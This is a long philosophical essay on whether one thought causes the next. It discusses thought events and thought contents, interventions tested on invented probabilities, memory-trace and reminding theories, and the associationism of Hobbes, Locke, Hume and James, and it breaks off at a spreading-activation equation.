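# Does one thought cause the next? Causal, associative and logical connections in trains of thought

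## What does it mean to ask whether one thought causes another?

A train of thought is a sequence of thoughts in one person's mind. People usually describe such sequences in words that sound causal, saying that one thought reminded them of the next, led to it, or made them think of it. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether that way of talking is accurate. For example, someone wonders how her friend Ann is doing, and a moment later she thinks that Ann's birthday is near and that she must buy a present. Did the wondering cause the thought about the birthday?

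The example comes from J (2025), in *Can a Thought Cause Another Thought?*, the opening post of a long discussion on an online philosophy forum. J expects most people to say that the thought of Ann reminded the thinker of the birthday. J adds that "caused her to remember it" also sounds natural, but may be loose talk. Below, A is the wondering and B is the thought about the birthday and the present. Whether A caused B depends on what sort of thing A and B are, and the word "thought" has two senses that give quite different answers.

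### Thought events and thought contents

A thought event is a particular, brief occurrence of thinking in one mind at one time. A thought content is what somebody thinks, and different people can think the same content at different times. If a woman and her brother both remember that Ann's birthday is near, there are two thought events but one content.

The philosopher Karl Popper's *Three Worlds* (1978) places this distinction within a general account of what exists. World 1 contains physical bodies. World 2 contains mental states and processes, so thought events belong there. World 3 contains the products of the human mind, such as theories, plans and symphonies, and Popper includes thought contents among them. His example is the statement that Leonardo thought a machine could be built that flies like a bird. Leonardo had this thought often, and each occasion was a different process with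 its own date. The occasions shared only their content.

The German logician Gottlob Frege had drawn the line earlier and more strictly, and his vocabulary can confuse a modern reader because he used the word "thought" only for the content. In *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, a selection from papers of 1897 to 1919, a thought is the sense of a sentence that is true or false. It is essentially timeless, belongs to no individual mind, and is the same for everyone who grasps it, so thinking does not create it. Frege compares mental processes to eddies in a river, which are neither true nor false and cannot contradict each other.

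Popper therefore argues that deducibility and incompatibility hold only between contents, while causal relations such as influence hold between processes. When historians say that Faraday influenced Maxwell, they mean that reading Faraday's papers partly caused some of Maxwell's thinking. When they say that some of the Buddha's thoughts resemble some of Christ's, they are comparing two doctrines without claiming that anyone's thinking affected anyone else's.

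If A and B are contents, the question of whether A caused B looks confused. Nobody says that 2 and 2 cause 4, as J remarks, and it is hard to see how something timeless could make something else happen at a particular time. If A and B are instead thought events, then B happened in the thinker's mind just after A, and it makes sense to ask whether A caused it.

Popper himself gives contents some causal role. He holds that theories change the physical world, but only when a mind grasps them. He also argues that a theory is more than an aspect of somebody's thinking, because special relativity had consequences that Einstein had not thought of in 1905, and it may have others that nobody will ever think of. This is a good argument that contents are independent of any particular thinker, but it gives less support to the claim that they cause anything by themselves, since on Popper's own account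 a consequence that nobody has grasped has no effect. Grasping it is a thought event. In Ann's case, then, the events are the candidates for cause and effect, and whether their meaning contributes to what they bring about is a further question.

The contents of thoughts still have one role in the causal question, because we use them to identify and classify thought events. We identify an event of wondering how Ann is by what the thinker wonders, and there is hardly any other way to identify it. To find out whether one kind of thought event tends to cause another, we would sort the events by their contents.

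### A connection thought of, or a connection between thoughts

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James noted the same ambiguity. Philosophers had looked for the principles that link each thought to the next, and James asked which kind of link they meant: "connection thought-of, or connection between thoughts?"

People can think of endlessly many connections between things. James's examples include cause and effect, part and whole, landlord and tenant, and master and servant. One can always say that the mind moved from one object to the next along some such relation. James grants that this is true but finds it useless for psychology, because thinking follows those relations only some of the time and nobody has yet explained why it follows a particular one at a particular moment. Someone who thinks of Ann and then of her birthday knows how the two are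 related, but also knows that Ann has a job, a sister and a bad knee. The fact that Ann has a birthday therefore cannot explain why the birthday came to mind at that moment and the knee did not. James wants psychology to explain how somebody who has just thought of one thing comes to think of another the next moment.

His own answer is that "association" has two senses. As an effect, association holds between the things thought of, here Ann and a date. As a cause, it holds between processes in the brain, which determine what the thinker will think of next. The laws of association concern how they might do so. James's distinction is not exactly Frege's, because James's "things" include friends and clocks, while Frege's contents are always true or false. But both distinctions allow that two topics can be closely connected without the event of thinking about one affecting the event of thinking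 about the other.

James admits that in some cases the distinction hardly matters. A child who has learned a counting rhyme thinks of its words in the order she heard them, so both the words and her thoughts of them are connected by succession. But most objects have turned up in many different surroundings and could bring any of them to mind. James complains that earlier writers on association could never predict what an object would bring to mind, and could only point out afterwards that the two things had once occurred together.

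### Succession, causation, association and logical consequence

The weakest possible connection between A and B is mere succession, in which B only comes after A. For example, the thinker wonders how Ann is and then notices that her own foot has gone to sleep. She would have noticed her foot even if she hadn't wondered about Ann.

An earlier event causes a later one only if it helps bring the later one about. For example, a woman thinks "Who can that be?" when the telephone rings, and she would not have thought this if it had not rung.

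An association is a learned link by which activating one mental representation tends to activate another, whatever their logical relation. The word "salt" brings "pepper" to mind, though no fact about pepper follows from a fact about salt. Such a link is a standing condition, which a person has even while asleep. Because associations are defined by activation, a transition between thoughts can be both associative and causal. When a member of the forum suggested that connections between thoughts are associative, J replied that this is not very informative until one knows whether associations include causal connections. On the definition above they do, or at least they include a tendency to cause. The thinker may have a strong association between Ann and Ann's birthday, but it may have had no effect on the afternoon in question.

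Logical consequence is a relation between the contents of thoughts, and it holds whether or not anyone draws the conclusion. If Ann was born on 12 March and today is 10 March, her birthday is two days away even if no one works it out. Popper gives the example of E = mc², which already followed from special relativity when Einstein wrote his first paper on the theory in 1905, though Einstein deduced it only later that year. People also regularly reach conclusions that do not follow from what they started with.

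This is why Frege, in *Der Gedanke* (1918), separates the causes of a belief from its proof. Error and knowledge both arise according to psychological laws, so explaining how someone came to believe something never proves it. Frege allows that logical laws may play some part in the mental process, but this possibility is not enough to establish truth, because something other than logic may also have been at work.

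In Ann's case, B cannot follow logically from A, or at least not from A alone. The thinker wonders "How is Ann?", and a question of that form is neither true nor false, so nothing about birthdays follows from it. Frege leaves such questions out of his account of thoughts because he regards them as incomplete sentences that need an answer to complete them. If more than succession connects A to B, the connection has to lie in what the thinker has learned about Ann, in what else was going on in the thinker's mind, or in both.

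### Three ways to get from A to B

If B's arrival just after A was no accident, one possibility is chaining, in which each item in the sequence triggers the next. Wondering about Ann brings on the thought of the birthday, and that may bring on the thought of a shop. James describes practised movements this way, with the first movement awakening the second, the second awakening the third, and so on to the end. J also has chaining in mind for Ann. Something, perhaps a picture or a scent, brings her to mind, and the thought of her starts the process that ends in B.

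Another possibility is a common cause, a third factor that produces both thoughts, so neither has to cause the other. A forum member called Dawnstorm, who comes from sociology, read the example this way from the start. On this reading, Ann has been in the back of the thinker's mind, and this background process produces first the wondering and then the thought about the birthday. Dawnstorm wrote the two possibilities as A → B and A ← [thinking of Ann] → B, and added that a second background process, perhaps one that keeps track of dates, would also have to be involved. J answered that the example was not meant to present this situation. Whoever invents an example can settle the matter that way, but someone who has just had the two thoughts would find it harder to tell, because she would notice the wondering followed by the thought about the birthday in either case.

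In the remaining arrangement, there are no separable links. The whole state of the mind at one moment produces the whole state at the next, and "A" and "B" are names for whatever happened to stand out. The best-known source of this view is James, who says in an earlier chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* that words like "chain" and "train" do not fit consciousness as it presents itself, because thought flows. When thunder breaks a silence, we hear thunder breaking upon silence, and the passage from one to the other is part of the thinking, as a joint in a bamboo is part of the wood. He says the same about the brain. If process a was recently active, then b, and now c, the present consciousness comes from c together with what remains of a and b, and it differs from what c alone would have produced. A total brain state also never recurs, since everything in between has altered the brain.

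This can be read in a weaker or a stronger way, and James's evidence mostly favours the weaker, in which every thought has many contributing causes and the thought just before it is only one of them. His illustration is a person reciting Tennyson's "Locksley Hall" from memory. The words "the ages" appear in two lines of the poem, followed by "in" in one and "one" in the other. The reciter does not slip from one line into the other, because the fading activity of all the earlier words favours the right continuation, which "ages" by itself could not have selected. The contributions are still distinct, since James adds them up. Another of his examples suggests that a single word can make a difference of its own by diverting the train of thought. A reciter who is waiting for the opening of a will that may make him a millionaire breaks off at the word "heir", overwhelmed by what it means to him.

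On the stronger reading, the state has no parts that could each be given a share of the outcome. James's main support for this is how thinking feels from within, which seems too little. A river has no joints either, but a dam at one point still changes what happens downstream. The fact that no brain state recurs is not much better support, because causal claims require events of the same kind, not exact repetition. Striking a match lights it, even though no two matches are exactly alike. James also traced links in his own thinking. One day in 1879 he looked at his clock and then found himself thinking about a Senate resolution on banknotes. He retraced the steps through the man who had repaired the clock's gong, the jeweller's shop where he had last seen the man, some shirt-studs bought there, the price of gold and the value of paper money. This is consistent with his other chapter, because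 the links are between the things he thought of, and he had never denied that those come one at a time.

### Setting a thought from outside

Chaining and a common cause look alike to the thinker, and a record of which thoughts followed which may not distinguish them either. An intervention can distinguish them by setting one factor from outside, independently of its usual causes, to see whether another changes. For example, a falling barometer comes before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one, because a drop in air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm.

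The same reasoning works for Ann with some invented numbers. Let C be a background concern with Ann, present half the time. When C is present, the thinker wonders how Ann is (A) with probability 0.8, and when it is absent, with probability 0.1. The thought of the birthday (B) has probability 0.6 with C and 0.05 without it. A has no effect on B whatever. Over 2,000 occasions one would expect these counts:

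| Situation | Occasions | Occasions on which B comes |
|---|---|---|
| C present, A occurs | 800 | 480 |
| C present, A does not occur | 200 | 120 |
| C absent, A occurs | 100 | 5 |
| C absent, A does not occur | 900 | 45 |

B occurs on 485 of the 900 occasions with A (about 0.54) and on 165 of the 1,100 without it (0.15). A thinker who kept a diary of A and B would find the thought of the birthday more than three times as common after the wondering as without it, and she would probably say that the one reminds her of the other. But the wondering is only a sign that the concern is present. The concern is present on 800 of the 900 occasions with A and on 200 of the 1,100 without it, and it accounts for the whole difference in how often B occurs.

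If something outside the thinker makes A occur on all 2,000 occasions without changing C, C is still present on 1,000 of them. B occurs on 600 of those and on 50 of the other 1,000, so its probability is 650/2,000, or 0.325. Preventing A on every occasion gives the same probability. The difference between 0.54 and 0.15 disappears because A has no effect on B.

Another thinker might have no background concern. In her, A occurs with probability 0.45 and directly raises the probability of B from 0.15 to 0.54. In the long run, her diary would show the same combinations of A and B, at the same frequencies, as the first thinker's. Even a very long record of A and B alone could not tell the two people apart. But making A occur in her would give B a probability of 0.54, and preventing A would give B a probability of 0.15.

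One thought may also both cause the next and share a cause with it, which is perhaps more realistic. Suppose that, for the thinker with the background concern, A adds 0.1 to the probability of B whether or not C is present. In the diary, B now follows A with probability 0.64 and follows the absence of A with probability 0.15, a difference of 0.49. Making A occur gives B a probability of 0.425, and preventing A gives it a probability of 0.325. The difference in the diary is therefore almost five times as large as A's effect on B.

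The example also shows what is wrong with a test that comes naturally to most people. J points out that we readily say things like "If I hadn't thought about Ann, I wouldn't have thought of her present." That sounds right under chaining, but it sounds equally right under a common cause if we imagine an afternoon when Ann was not on the thinker's mind at all. Imagining such an afternoon removes C along with A, whereas an intervention removes A and leaves C in place.

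The test also has the advantage of leaving open how mind and brain are related. J objects to a chatbot's claim that causation always involves a physical connection between events, because the claim presupposes that thoughts can be causes only if they are physical. The definition of intervention doesn't presuppose this, since it requires only that one can set A and observe B, whatever A is made of.

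Such a test is hard to carry out on a real person. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a colleague asks the thinker, "How is Ann these days?" The coin makes the question independent of whatever the thinker had on her mind before. But the question may also arouse the background concern, C, which would make B more frequent even if the wondering did nothing. A clean intervention would have to produce the wondering without stirring up anything else to do with Ann, and it is not obvious what could do that. If nothing could, one might begin to doubt that the concern and the wondering are two separate factors, which would give some support to the picture of a mind without separable links.

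Even a clean result would apply to a kind of occasion rather than to any single one. In the mixed case, B follows A on 575 of the 900 occasions when A arises in the ordinary way, and on about 485 of those 575, B would have occurred without A's help. The figures don't show which occasions make up the other 90 or so, so a thinker who wants to know whether A led to B on a particular occasion can only get a probability.

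### If causality is the wrong frame

In the exchange with Dawnstorm, J suggested that causality might be "altogether the wrong way" to think about sequences of thoughts. That could mean several things, and different evidence would bear on each.

It could mean that B simply came after A, as the numb foot came after the wondering, without A causing B or a third factor causing both. This is always possible for a single pair of thoughts. It becomes hard to believe when the pair keeps recurring, because a lasting difference like that between 0.54 and 0.15 needs an explanation, and mere succession doesn't provide one.

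It could also mean that the causation lies elsewhere, in a background concern or in the brain. J quotes Nietzsche, who called it an illusion that one thought is the immediate cause of another and placed the real connections below consciousness. James also located the causes elsewhere, in brain processes. Both views hold that thoughts have causes but deny that A has the causal role the thinker would have given it, and an intervention on A could count for or against them.

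The most radical view is that the question does not apply. It does not apply to the contents of thoughts, just as 2 and 2 do not cause 4, but we can ask about thought events instead. The question would fail for thought events too if wondering about Ann, for example, were not a distinct part of the thinker's state that could be changed from outside. Someone who believes this would have to show that nothing could change whether she wonders about Ann without also changing the rest of her mind, and observing that thinking flows is not enough to show that.

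## What are we claiming when we say that one thing reminded us of another?

The woman who wonders how Ann is and then thinks of the birthday would probably say that wondering about Ann reminded her of the birthday. In the sense that matters here, "A reminded her of B" means that A brought B to mind on a particular occasion. A may be a thought, a smell, a photograph or a remark, and B may be a person, an event, a fact or a job to be done. "Remind" can also be used without reporting an event. "Your brother reminds me of a heron" may only mean that the two look alike, which can be true even when the speaker isn't thinking of either.

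### Conditions on reminding

For A to remind someone of B, B has to come to mind after A appears, but that is not enough. She also noticed her numb foot after wondering about Ann, and nobody would say that wondering about Ann reminded her of her foot.

A stronger condition is that B would not have come to mind without A, but this is neither necessary nor sufficient for A to have reminded the thinker of B. It is not necessary because something else might have brought B to mind. Suppose she has set her phone to show "Ann's birthday" at noon, and a second before noon a photograph of Ann brings the birthday to mind. She would have thought of it a second later anyway, but the photograph still reminded her. The condition is not sufficient because it is also met by things that don't remind her of B. She would not have thought of the birthday if she had been asleep, but being awake did not remind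 her of it.

A thinker can be reminded of B only if she already knew B or at least had the idea of it. If a friend tells her that Ann has moved to Leeds, and this is news to her, he has informed her, not reminded her. But a cloud can remind her of a dragon if she has the idea of a dragon, which she can get from books. In the example of Ann's birthday, the thinker had only part of B beforehand. She knew the date of the birthday, but she had to work out from today's date that it was near, and she may have decided only then to buy a present. Strictly speaking, the wondering reminded her of the birthday, and she got to the rest by other steps.

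A reminder is often related in content to what it brings to mind, but it need not be. A knot in a handkerchief can remind its owner to post a letter, and a song can remind someone of a car accident because it was on the radio at the time. If we counted "he tied it with the letter in mind" and "it was on the radio" as relations in content, then almost any two things would be related, as James saw, and requiring such a relation would exclude almost nothing.

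The thinker also doesn't have to be able to say how A led to B. A smell on a staircase can remind someone of her grandmother's kitchen without her knowing why. She may not even have noticed what reminded her. Suppose a café plays a song that Ann used to hum, and the thinker, who hasn't noticed the song, starts to wonder about Ann. Her companion, who was listening, says that it must have been the song, and may well be right. Even when the thinker can confidently explain what prompted her thought, she can be wrong.

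We are still claiming that B draws on something she had acquired before and that A helped bring it to mind. This is a causal claim, but it is still too broad. Suppose a wasp makes her drop a cup, the noise brings her neighbour to the door, and the neighbour mentions Ann's birthday. The wasp helped cause her to think of the birthday, but only the neighbour reminded her of it. A reminder has to work more directly, by engaging what she has retained. Philosophers have written a good deal about how the past and the present combine in memory, but mostly in discussing remembering rather than reminding.

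### A trace and a cue

Michaelian and Robins's *Beyond the causal theory* starts from the natural thought that someone can recall a recent dinner with a friend because she experienced it. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher developed this thought into a full theory in "Remembering" (1966), and the theory came to dominate the philosophy of memory.

Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote the theory's three conditions for remembering a past event. The person must represent the event now, within certain limits of accuracy. She must have observed it at the time or, if it was something private such as an itch, have had it herself. And her experience of it must have helped produce a state in her, or a series of states, that finally helped produce the present representation. This lasting state is the memory trace.

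"Operative" is Martin and Deutscher's term, which they needed for the link between an experience and the memory of it. An operative condition may be necessary or sufficient for a result, but it doesn't have to be either, and it can be operative even if another method would have produced the result at the same time. The term also applies to the phone example. The photograph was operative in bringing the birthday to mind, and the phone was not, although the phone would have brought it to mind a second later.

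Martin and Deutscher then add further requirements, because the wrong kind of causal chain can connect an experience with a later report. In their example, Kent has an accident and tells Gray about it. A second accident destroys Kent's memory of the first. Gray tells him the story, and Kent can describe the first accident again. An unbroken causal chain runs from the accident through Gray to this description, but Kent does not remember the accident and can only repeat what Gray told him.

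Martin and Deutscher deny that the trouble comes from the chain's leaving Kent's body. They imagine a student who can't remember what he has read in a chemistry book, so he burns the formulas into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the exam. The chain never leaves his body, yet he still doesn't remember what he read. They also imagine creatures who remember just as we do, but only while connected to a metal box that they receive at birth. On their theory, the trace can be anywhere, as long as it has the right relation to the original experience and the right role in producing the memory.

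A cue is anything in the surroundings or the mind that prompts a retrieval from memory. In the causal theory, a reminder is a cue, and it is a partial cause of the memory, along with the trace. *Russell on Mnemic Causation* (Bernecker, 2001) reproduces a diagram of this arrangement by the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. A past event leaves a trace, the trace persists, and a later stimulus activates it, producing a memory. In the thinker's case, learning the date of Ann's birthday left the trace, and today's wondering was the stimulus. Neither would have been enough on its own. She has had the trace for years without constantly thinking of birthdays, and the same wondering would not have brought the date to mind in somebody who had never learned it.

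So when she says that the wondering reminded her of the birthday, she mentions the recent cause but not the standing one, just as people say that a match started a fire without mentioning the oxygen. This does not answer James's question of why she thought of the birthday and not Ann's bad knee, since she presumably has a trace of the knee too. The answer depends on how retrieval works.

The theory also helps distinguish reminding someone of a fact from telling them again. If the thinker's brother says "It's Ann's birthday on Thursday", we would say that he reminded her, although his remark contains everything she then thinks. That is true if his remark revives her own memory trace of the fact. But if she had lost the fact completely and now believes it only because he said so, she is in Kent's position, and he has told her again. Deutscher later described the difference with another version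 of Kent's story, in which the past begins to return as Gray talks, and Kent feels that he is about to remember much more than Gray has told him. A rough test is whether she can add anything, such as what they all ate last year, but her own trace might be operative and still yield no more than her brother supplied.

Sutton and Windhorst doubt that what comes from the trace can be separated so neatly from what comes from the cue. In their example, a woman sees a car crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone tells her that it was green, and later she remembers it as green. The corrected memory is more accurate, but its colour does not come from the crash, so it would not count as remembering by Martin and Deutscher's conditions. Sutton and Windhorst think that such mixtures are normal, and that we may have to drop either accuracy or a continuous chain from the definition.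 This seems to me a smaller problem for reminding than for remembering.

A reminder can bring back a person's memories and add new information at the same time. It has still reminded her if some of those memories contributed to what she then thought. The difference between reminding her and telling her is therefore one of degree.

### Russell's mnemic causation

Bertrand Russell had earlier tried to explain recollection without appealing to a memory trace. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he considers a man who smells peat smoke and recalls an occasion when he smelt it before. Another man, who never had that experience, smells the same smoke and recalls no such occasion, so the smoke alone cannot be the cause. Russell proposed counting the earlier occasion itself, together with the smoke, as part of the immediate cause. He called this "mnemic causation". We would ordinarily call the earlier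 occasion a remote cause, which works through a chain of events leading up to the present. In mnemic causation, the past event contributes directly, without such a chain.

Russell proposed mnemic causation out of caution, because nobody had observed a trace. He pointed out that although brain injuries can destroy memories, this shows only that remembering requires a suitable brain, not that a suitable brain would be enough without the past event. He doubted that mnemic causation was the final explanation, and his working hypothesis was that experience affects us by changing the brain.

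Broad asked how his perception of a town he visited last year can do anything now, when it has ceased to exist and, on Russell's theory, nothing that now exists continues it. Bernecker finds this objection unconvincing because it treats causes as things that act. Russell held that causation is only regular sequence, and a sequence can be regular even if there is a gap in time. But this reply depends on Russell's view of causation, which has trouble explaining why a falling barometer doesn't cause the storm that regularly follows it. The idea of an intervention gives Russell a better defence. If a coin toss had decided whether the man visited the cottage with the peat fire, what he recalls today would depend on the toss, whether or not anything in between carried the effect.

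Choosing between Russell and the trace theory would require intervening on the brain between the original experience and the later memory. In the 1940s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the surface of the brain in patients who were awake during operations for epilepsy. Some of them reported sudden memories, such as hearing one of their children speak among the noises of the neighbourhood. Bernecker regards the results as suggestive but inconclusive. Only 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes Penfield stimulated had such experiences, and Penfield did not test whether stimulating the same place again brought back the same memory. If these were real memories, the patients had also had the original experiences, so Russell could say that the electrode had merely replaced the peat smoke as the trigger.

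A case that Bernecker adapts from Martin and Deutscher counts more heavily in favour of traces. Bert has taken a drug that makes him accept any credible suggestion about his past, but he can still remember normally when nobody prompts him. Suppose someone mentions an event that Bert did witness, and Bert then describes it. If there are traces, whether he remembered the event or only accepted the suggestion depends on whether his trace of it helped produce his description. If the causation is mnemic, nothing between the event and the description could settle the question.

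### Remembering without a causal process

Other philosophers denied that remembering requires a causal process. In *An Argument for the Logical Notion of a Memory Trace*, Rosen (1975) describes a "very effective campaign" over the previous decade against explaining memory by traces. During that decade, Roger Squires treated remembering as retaining what one has learned in "Memory Unchained" (1969), and denied that retaining something requires a causal chain between having it earlier and having it later. If a coat was blue yesterday and is still blue today, it would be strange to say that yesterday's blueness caused today's. Bernecker describes a view of this kind, on which somebody who witnesses an event acquires a disposition to represent it, keeps the disposition, and exercises it when she thinks of the event. Wittgenstein had similar doubts, and asked why a trace must have been left in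 his nervous system for him to recognise a man he saw years ago.

Deutscher replied that anyone who says a capacity has continued is committed to some process that keeps it going. The coat stays blue because the dye stays in the cloth. This is convincing as a claim about how the world works, but it doesn't follow that people who say "I remember" are talking about traces. Bernecker, who defends traces, concedes this. Children learn what "eating" means long before they hear of digestive juices, and they learn "remembering" the same way. Rosen's argument for traces also goes beyond the meaning of the word, because she derives them from empirical assumptions, one of which is that causes and effects must be contiguous in space and time.

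Norman Malcolm objected to the trace itself, which Martin and Deutscher had required to be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered. He argued that this requirement assumes the mind and the world each divide into elements in a single natural way, so that the two sets can match. Yet it is hard to say, for example, how many elements a dinner with a friend has. Bernecker later took up the same objection. Sutton and Windhorst answer that Martin and Deutscher required much less. The trace needs only at least as many features as there are details the person can relate, and Martin and Deutscher themselves doubted whether it makes sense to speak of all the features of anything. This answer meets the objection, but it also makes the requirement weak.

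Most of this dispute concerns the link between past learning and present memory, and the reminder still plays a part whichever side is right. Russell still counts the peat smoke as a partial cause. If Squires is right about retention, something must still trigger the disposition at one moment rather than another, just as sugar in the cupboard is soluble all along but doesn't dissolve until someone puts it in tea.

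### Anscombe's mental causes

Someone who says that A reminded her of B could be answering the question "What made you think of that?" In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe calls the thing named in such an answer a "mental cause", meaning whatever the person saw, heard, felt or had come into her mind that led up to an action, a thought or a feeling.

Anscombe approached mental causes through what she called non-observational knowledge. People usually know how their legs are placed without looking or relying on any particular sensation. They can also know some causes in this way. Someone who jumps at a bang can say what made her jump without working it out from past bangs and jumps. By contrast, someone whose body jerks as she falls asleep knows that it moved, but she does not know why in this way.

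Mental causes also differ from reasons. In an example from Speaks (2004), *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, a mental image of a book reminds a man that he has left something at home, and he turns back. The image is a mental cause of his turning back but not his reason, which is presumably that he wants the thing he left. A reason also need not be a mental cause, since somebody may fetch apples because she wants some without the desire ever being a conscious event. Anscombe also distinguishes mental causes from motives such as revenge, because revenge involves ideas of good and harm. She does not claim that the line between reasons and mental causes is always sharp, and one of her unclear cases is "I put it down because he told me to".

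Ordinary reminding fits this description fairly well. Wondering about Ann led to the thought of her birthday, the thinker can say so without evidence, and her wondering is no reason to believe that the birthday is near. But a mental cause of a thought is not always a reminder. If a bang makes someone think that a tyre has burst, she forms a new belief about what is happening in the street rather than being reminded of something. Some reminders are also not mental causes in Anscombe's sense. The thinker in the café had not noticed the song, so she could not have named it as the cause. Her companion worked out the connection by observation.

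People also probably don't always know without observation what reminded them. When James traced his thoughts from the clock to the banknotes, he had to reconstruct the steps. Even an immediate answer can be wrong. Speaks objects to Anscombe's account of intentional action on the grounds that people who deceive themselves may have false beliefs about why they act, and sees no way around the objection. The same objection applies to thoughts. Suppose that the song in the café was also playing at Ann's last birthday party, and that it made the thinker both wonder about Ann and think of the birthday. The thinker would still sincerely say that wondering about Ann had reminded her of the birthday, and her companion would have good grounds for doubting it.

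## By what mechanism does one thought call up another?

Suppose that wondering about Ann did remind the thinker of the birthday. An account of the mechanism has to explain how one thought can bring up another, and why this one brought up the birthday rather than, say, Ann's bad knee. Philosophers proposed such mechanisms about three centuries before psychologists could test them, and modern models still use much of what the philosophers proposed.

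### Hobbes, Locke and Hume on trains of ideas

In *Of the Consequence or Train of Imaginations*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes recalls a conversation about the civil war in which someone asked what a Roman penny was worth. The question seemed unrelated, but Hobbes thought the man had gone from thinking of the war to the handing over of the king to his enemies, then to the betrayal of Christ, and then to the thirty pence paid for it.

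Hobbes gives a physical explanation, in which imaginings are motions left over in us from sensing. If one motion closely followed another in sensing, the two stick together afterwards, so when the first returns, the second follows, as water on a flat table follows a finger. Since the same thing has had different successors at different times, nobody can be certain what will come to mind next, only that it will be something that has followed the current thought before. Hobbes adds that a strong desire can guide the train of thought, because it keeps returning and brings wandering thoughts back to the means of satisfying it.

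In *An essay concerning human understanding*, John Locke used a similar picture to explain why sensible people hold on to unreasonable ideas. He held that some ideas belong together by nature, and reason traces their connections. Others are joined only by chance or custom, as when a maid tells a child stories about goblins in the dark and the child can never again think of darkness without them. Locke suggests that repeated motions in the body wear a smooth path, which later motions follow easily. He also tells of a young man who learned to dance in a room with an old trunk in it, and afterwards could dance well only when that trunk or one like it was in the room.

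Locke thinks argument can't remove such an association once it has settled. A mother who has lost a child gets no relief from reasonable consolations until time and disuse have separated the thought of the child from the joy and the loss. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold a modern version of this view in *Non-Inferential Transitions*. Someone who had seen pictures of two unrelated people side by side two hundred times would think of one when she thought of the other, even if she knew full well that they had nothing in common. To weaken the association, she would have to see each without the other.

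Locke had treated association mainly as a fault in thinking. David Hume, in *Of the connexion or association of ideas*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), made it a general principle of the imagination, "a gentle force, which commonly prevails". He thought three relations lead the mind from one idea to another: resemblance, contiguity in time or place, and cause and effect. Hume's *Of the Association of Ideas* (1748) gives an example of each: a picture makes us think of the person it shows, the mention of one apartment in a building makes us ask about the others, and the thought of a wound makes us think of pain.

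Resemblance fills a gap in Hobbes's account. He had said that every transition in thought repeats one in the senses, but nobody had seen the king handed over and then the betrayal of Christ. The man may have heard a preacher compare them, but it is at least as likely that one event brought the other to mind because they were alike. Hume also observed that two things can be connected through a third, and that the connection weakens with each step, as the tie between distant cousins is weaker than that between brothers.

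### The circle in Hume

Hume seems to argue in a circle, explaining association partly by cause and effect, the last of his three relations, and our idea of cause and effect by association. He says that we pass from the thought of a wound to the thought of pain because wounds cause pain. But in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, he explains our idea of causation by the way our thoughts follow one another. When we watch one billiard ball strike another, we find only that the two events are close together and that one comes before the other. After many similar collisions we still see nothing more in the balls, but when we see the first event, we now feel our thoughts pass to the one that usually follows. Hume argues that this feeling is the source of our idea of a necessary connection.

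Hume doesn't need the idea of causation to explain the habit, so the circle is not vicious. A person passes from the thought of a wound to the thought of pain because, in her experience, pain has regularly followed wounds. A small child can form this habit from experience without having any idea of a necessary connection. That idea comes later, from feeling the habit operate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Hume counts cause and effect both as a "natural" relation, which carries the mind from one idea to the next, and as a "philosophical" one, which we find by comparing things. The natural relation can operate in someone who has never made the comparison.

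This answer makes cause and effect look rather like contiguity, since it explains the association mostly by repeated pairing. David Hartley, who published a psychology based on association in 1749, recognised contiguity as the only principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* defends the more usual reading, on which Hume's principle of cause and effect is independent of contiguity. One reason to separate them is that contiguity links particular things, such as this room and the next, whereas a regularity between kinds of event can make us think of pain when we see a wound unlike any we have had.

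Hume's wording may also be circular. He says that repetition "produces" the habit and that custom "determines" the mind, yet he warns that words such as "power", "energy" and "productive quality" mean nearly the same thing and so can't define one another. He would reply that we find only constant conjunction in the mind, as in matter, so "repetition produces the habit" means that habits of this kind regularly follow repetitions of this kind.

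Hume can explain association without circularity, but regularity isn't enough to show that one thought caused the next. Russell had the same problem with the barometer, which regularly falls before a storm without causing it.

### James's brain processes

James accepted the force of habit but rejected the simple, unchanging ideas that earlier writers thought it connected. He thought that things, rather than ideas, are associated in the mind, and that brain processes cause the association. His basic law is that if two brain processes have been active together or in immediate succession, either one tends to excite the other when it recurs.

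Every brain process has been active alongside many others, so this law alone doesn't determine what comes next. James therefore adds that the activity at any point in the cortex is the sum of the tendencies of all other points to discharge into it. Each tendency increases with the number of times the two points have been active together and with the intensity of that activity, and a rival point can draw some of the discharge away. Several influences together can thus have an effect that none could have alone. Every year James had to learn the names of a large class seated in alphabetical order. When he met a student in the street, seeing the face hardly ever brought back the name. But it might remind him of the student's seat, the neighbours' faces and a rough place in the alphabet, and together these usually brought back the name.

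James treats a purpose as one more influence, a brain process that stays active while the thoughts change. If he thinks of Paris when he is hungry, he will probably think next of its restaurants. The thought of Paris and his hunger both help cause the thought of restaurants. Without the hunger, he might have thought of a museum.

He lists four things that make an associate more likely to come up: habit, recency, vividness and agreement with one's mood. A book by a philosopher named Göring had usually made him think of the opinions in it, but the day after he learned that Göring had drowned himself, it made him think of suicide. He admits that these four factors don't always determine which associate comes up. In his train of thought from the clock to the banknotes, the jeweller's shop reminded him of some shirt-studs, though he had bought a chain there more recently, and it had cost more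 and meant more to him. He could only suggest that the brain process for the studs happened to be easier to excite at that moment.

James also does without resemblance as a separate principle. When somebody passes from the moon to a football, the process for roundness stays active after the rest of the thought has faded, and it then excites other processes that have accompanied it. In the conversation that Hobbes describes, the thought of a betrayal could likewise have stayed active while the king faded from the man's mind, and then brought Christ to mind. But James could not measure any of these processes, so he could fit his account to almost any train of thought after the event, which is what he had complained of in earlier writers on association.

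### Spreading activation

In *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing* (1975), the psychologists Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus described memory as a network. Each concept is a node, and links of different strengths connect related concepts. Thinking of a concept activates its node, and the activation spreads along the links to neighbouring nodes and then to their neighbours, weakening with distance and fading with time. Activation that reaches a node from several directions adds up, as in James's account.

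ACT-R, a computer model of the mind that John Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, contains a simple equation for this:

activation of an item = base level + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

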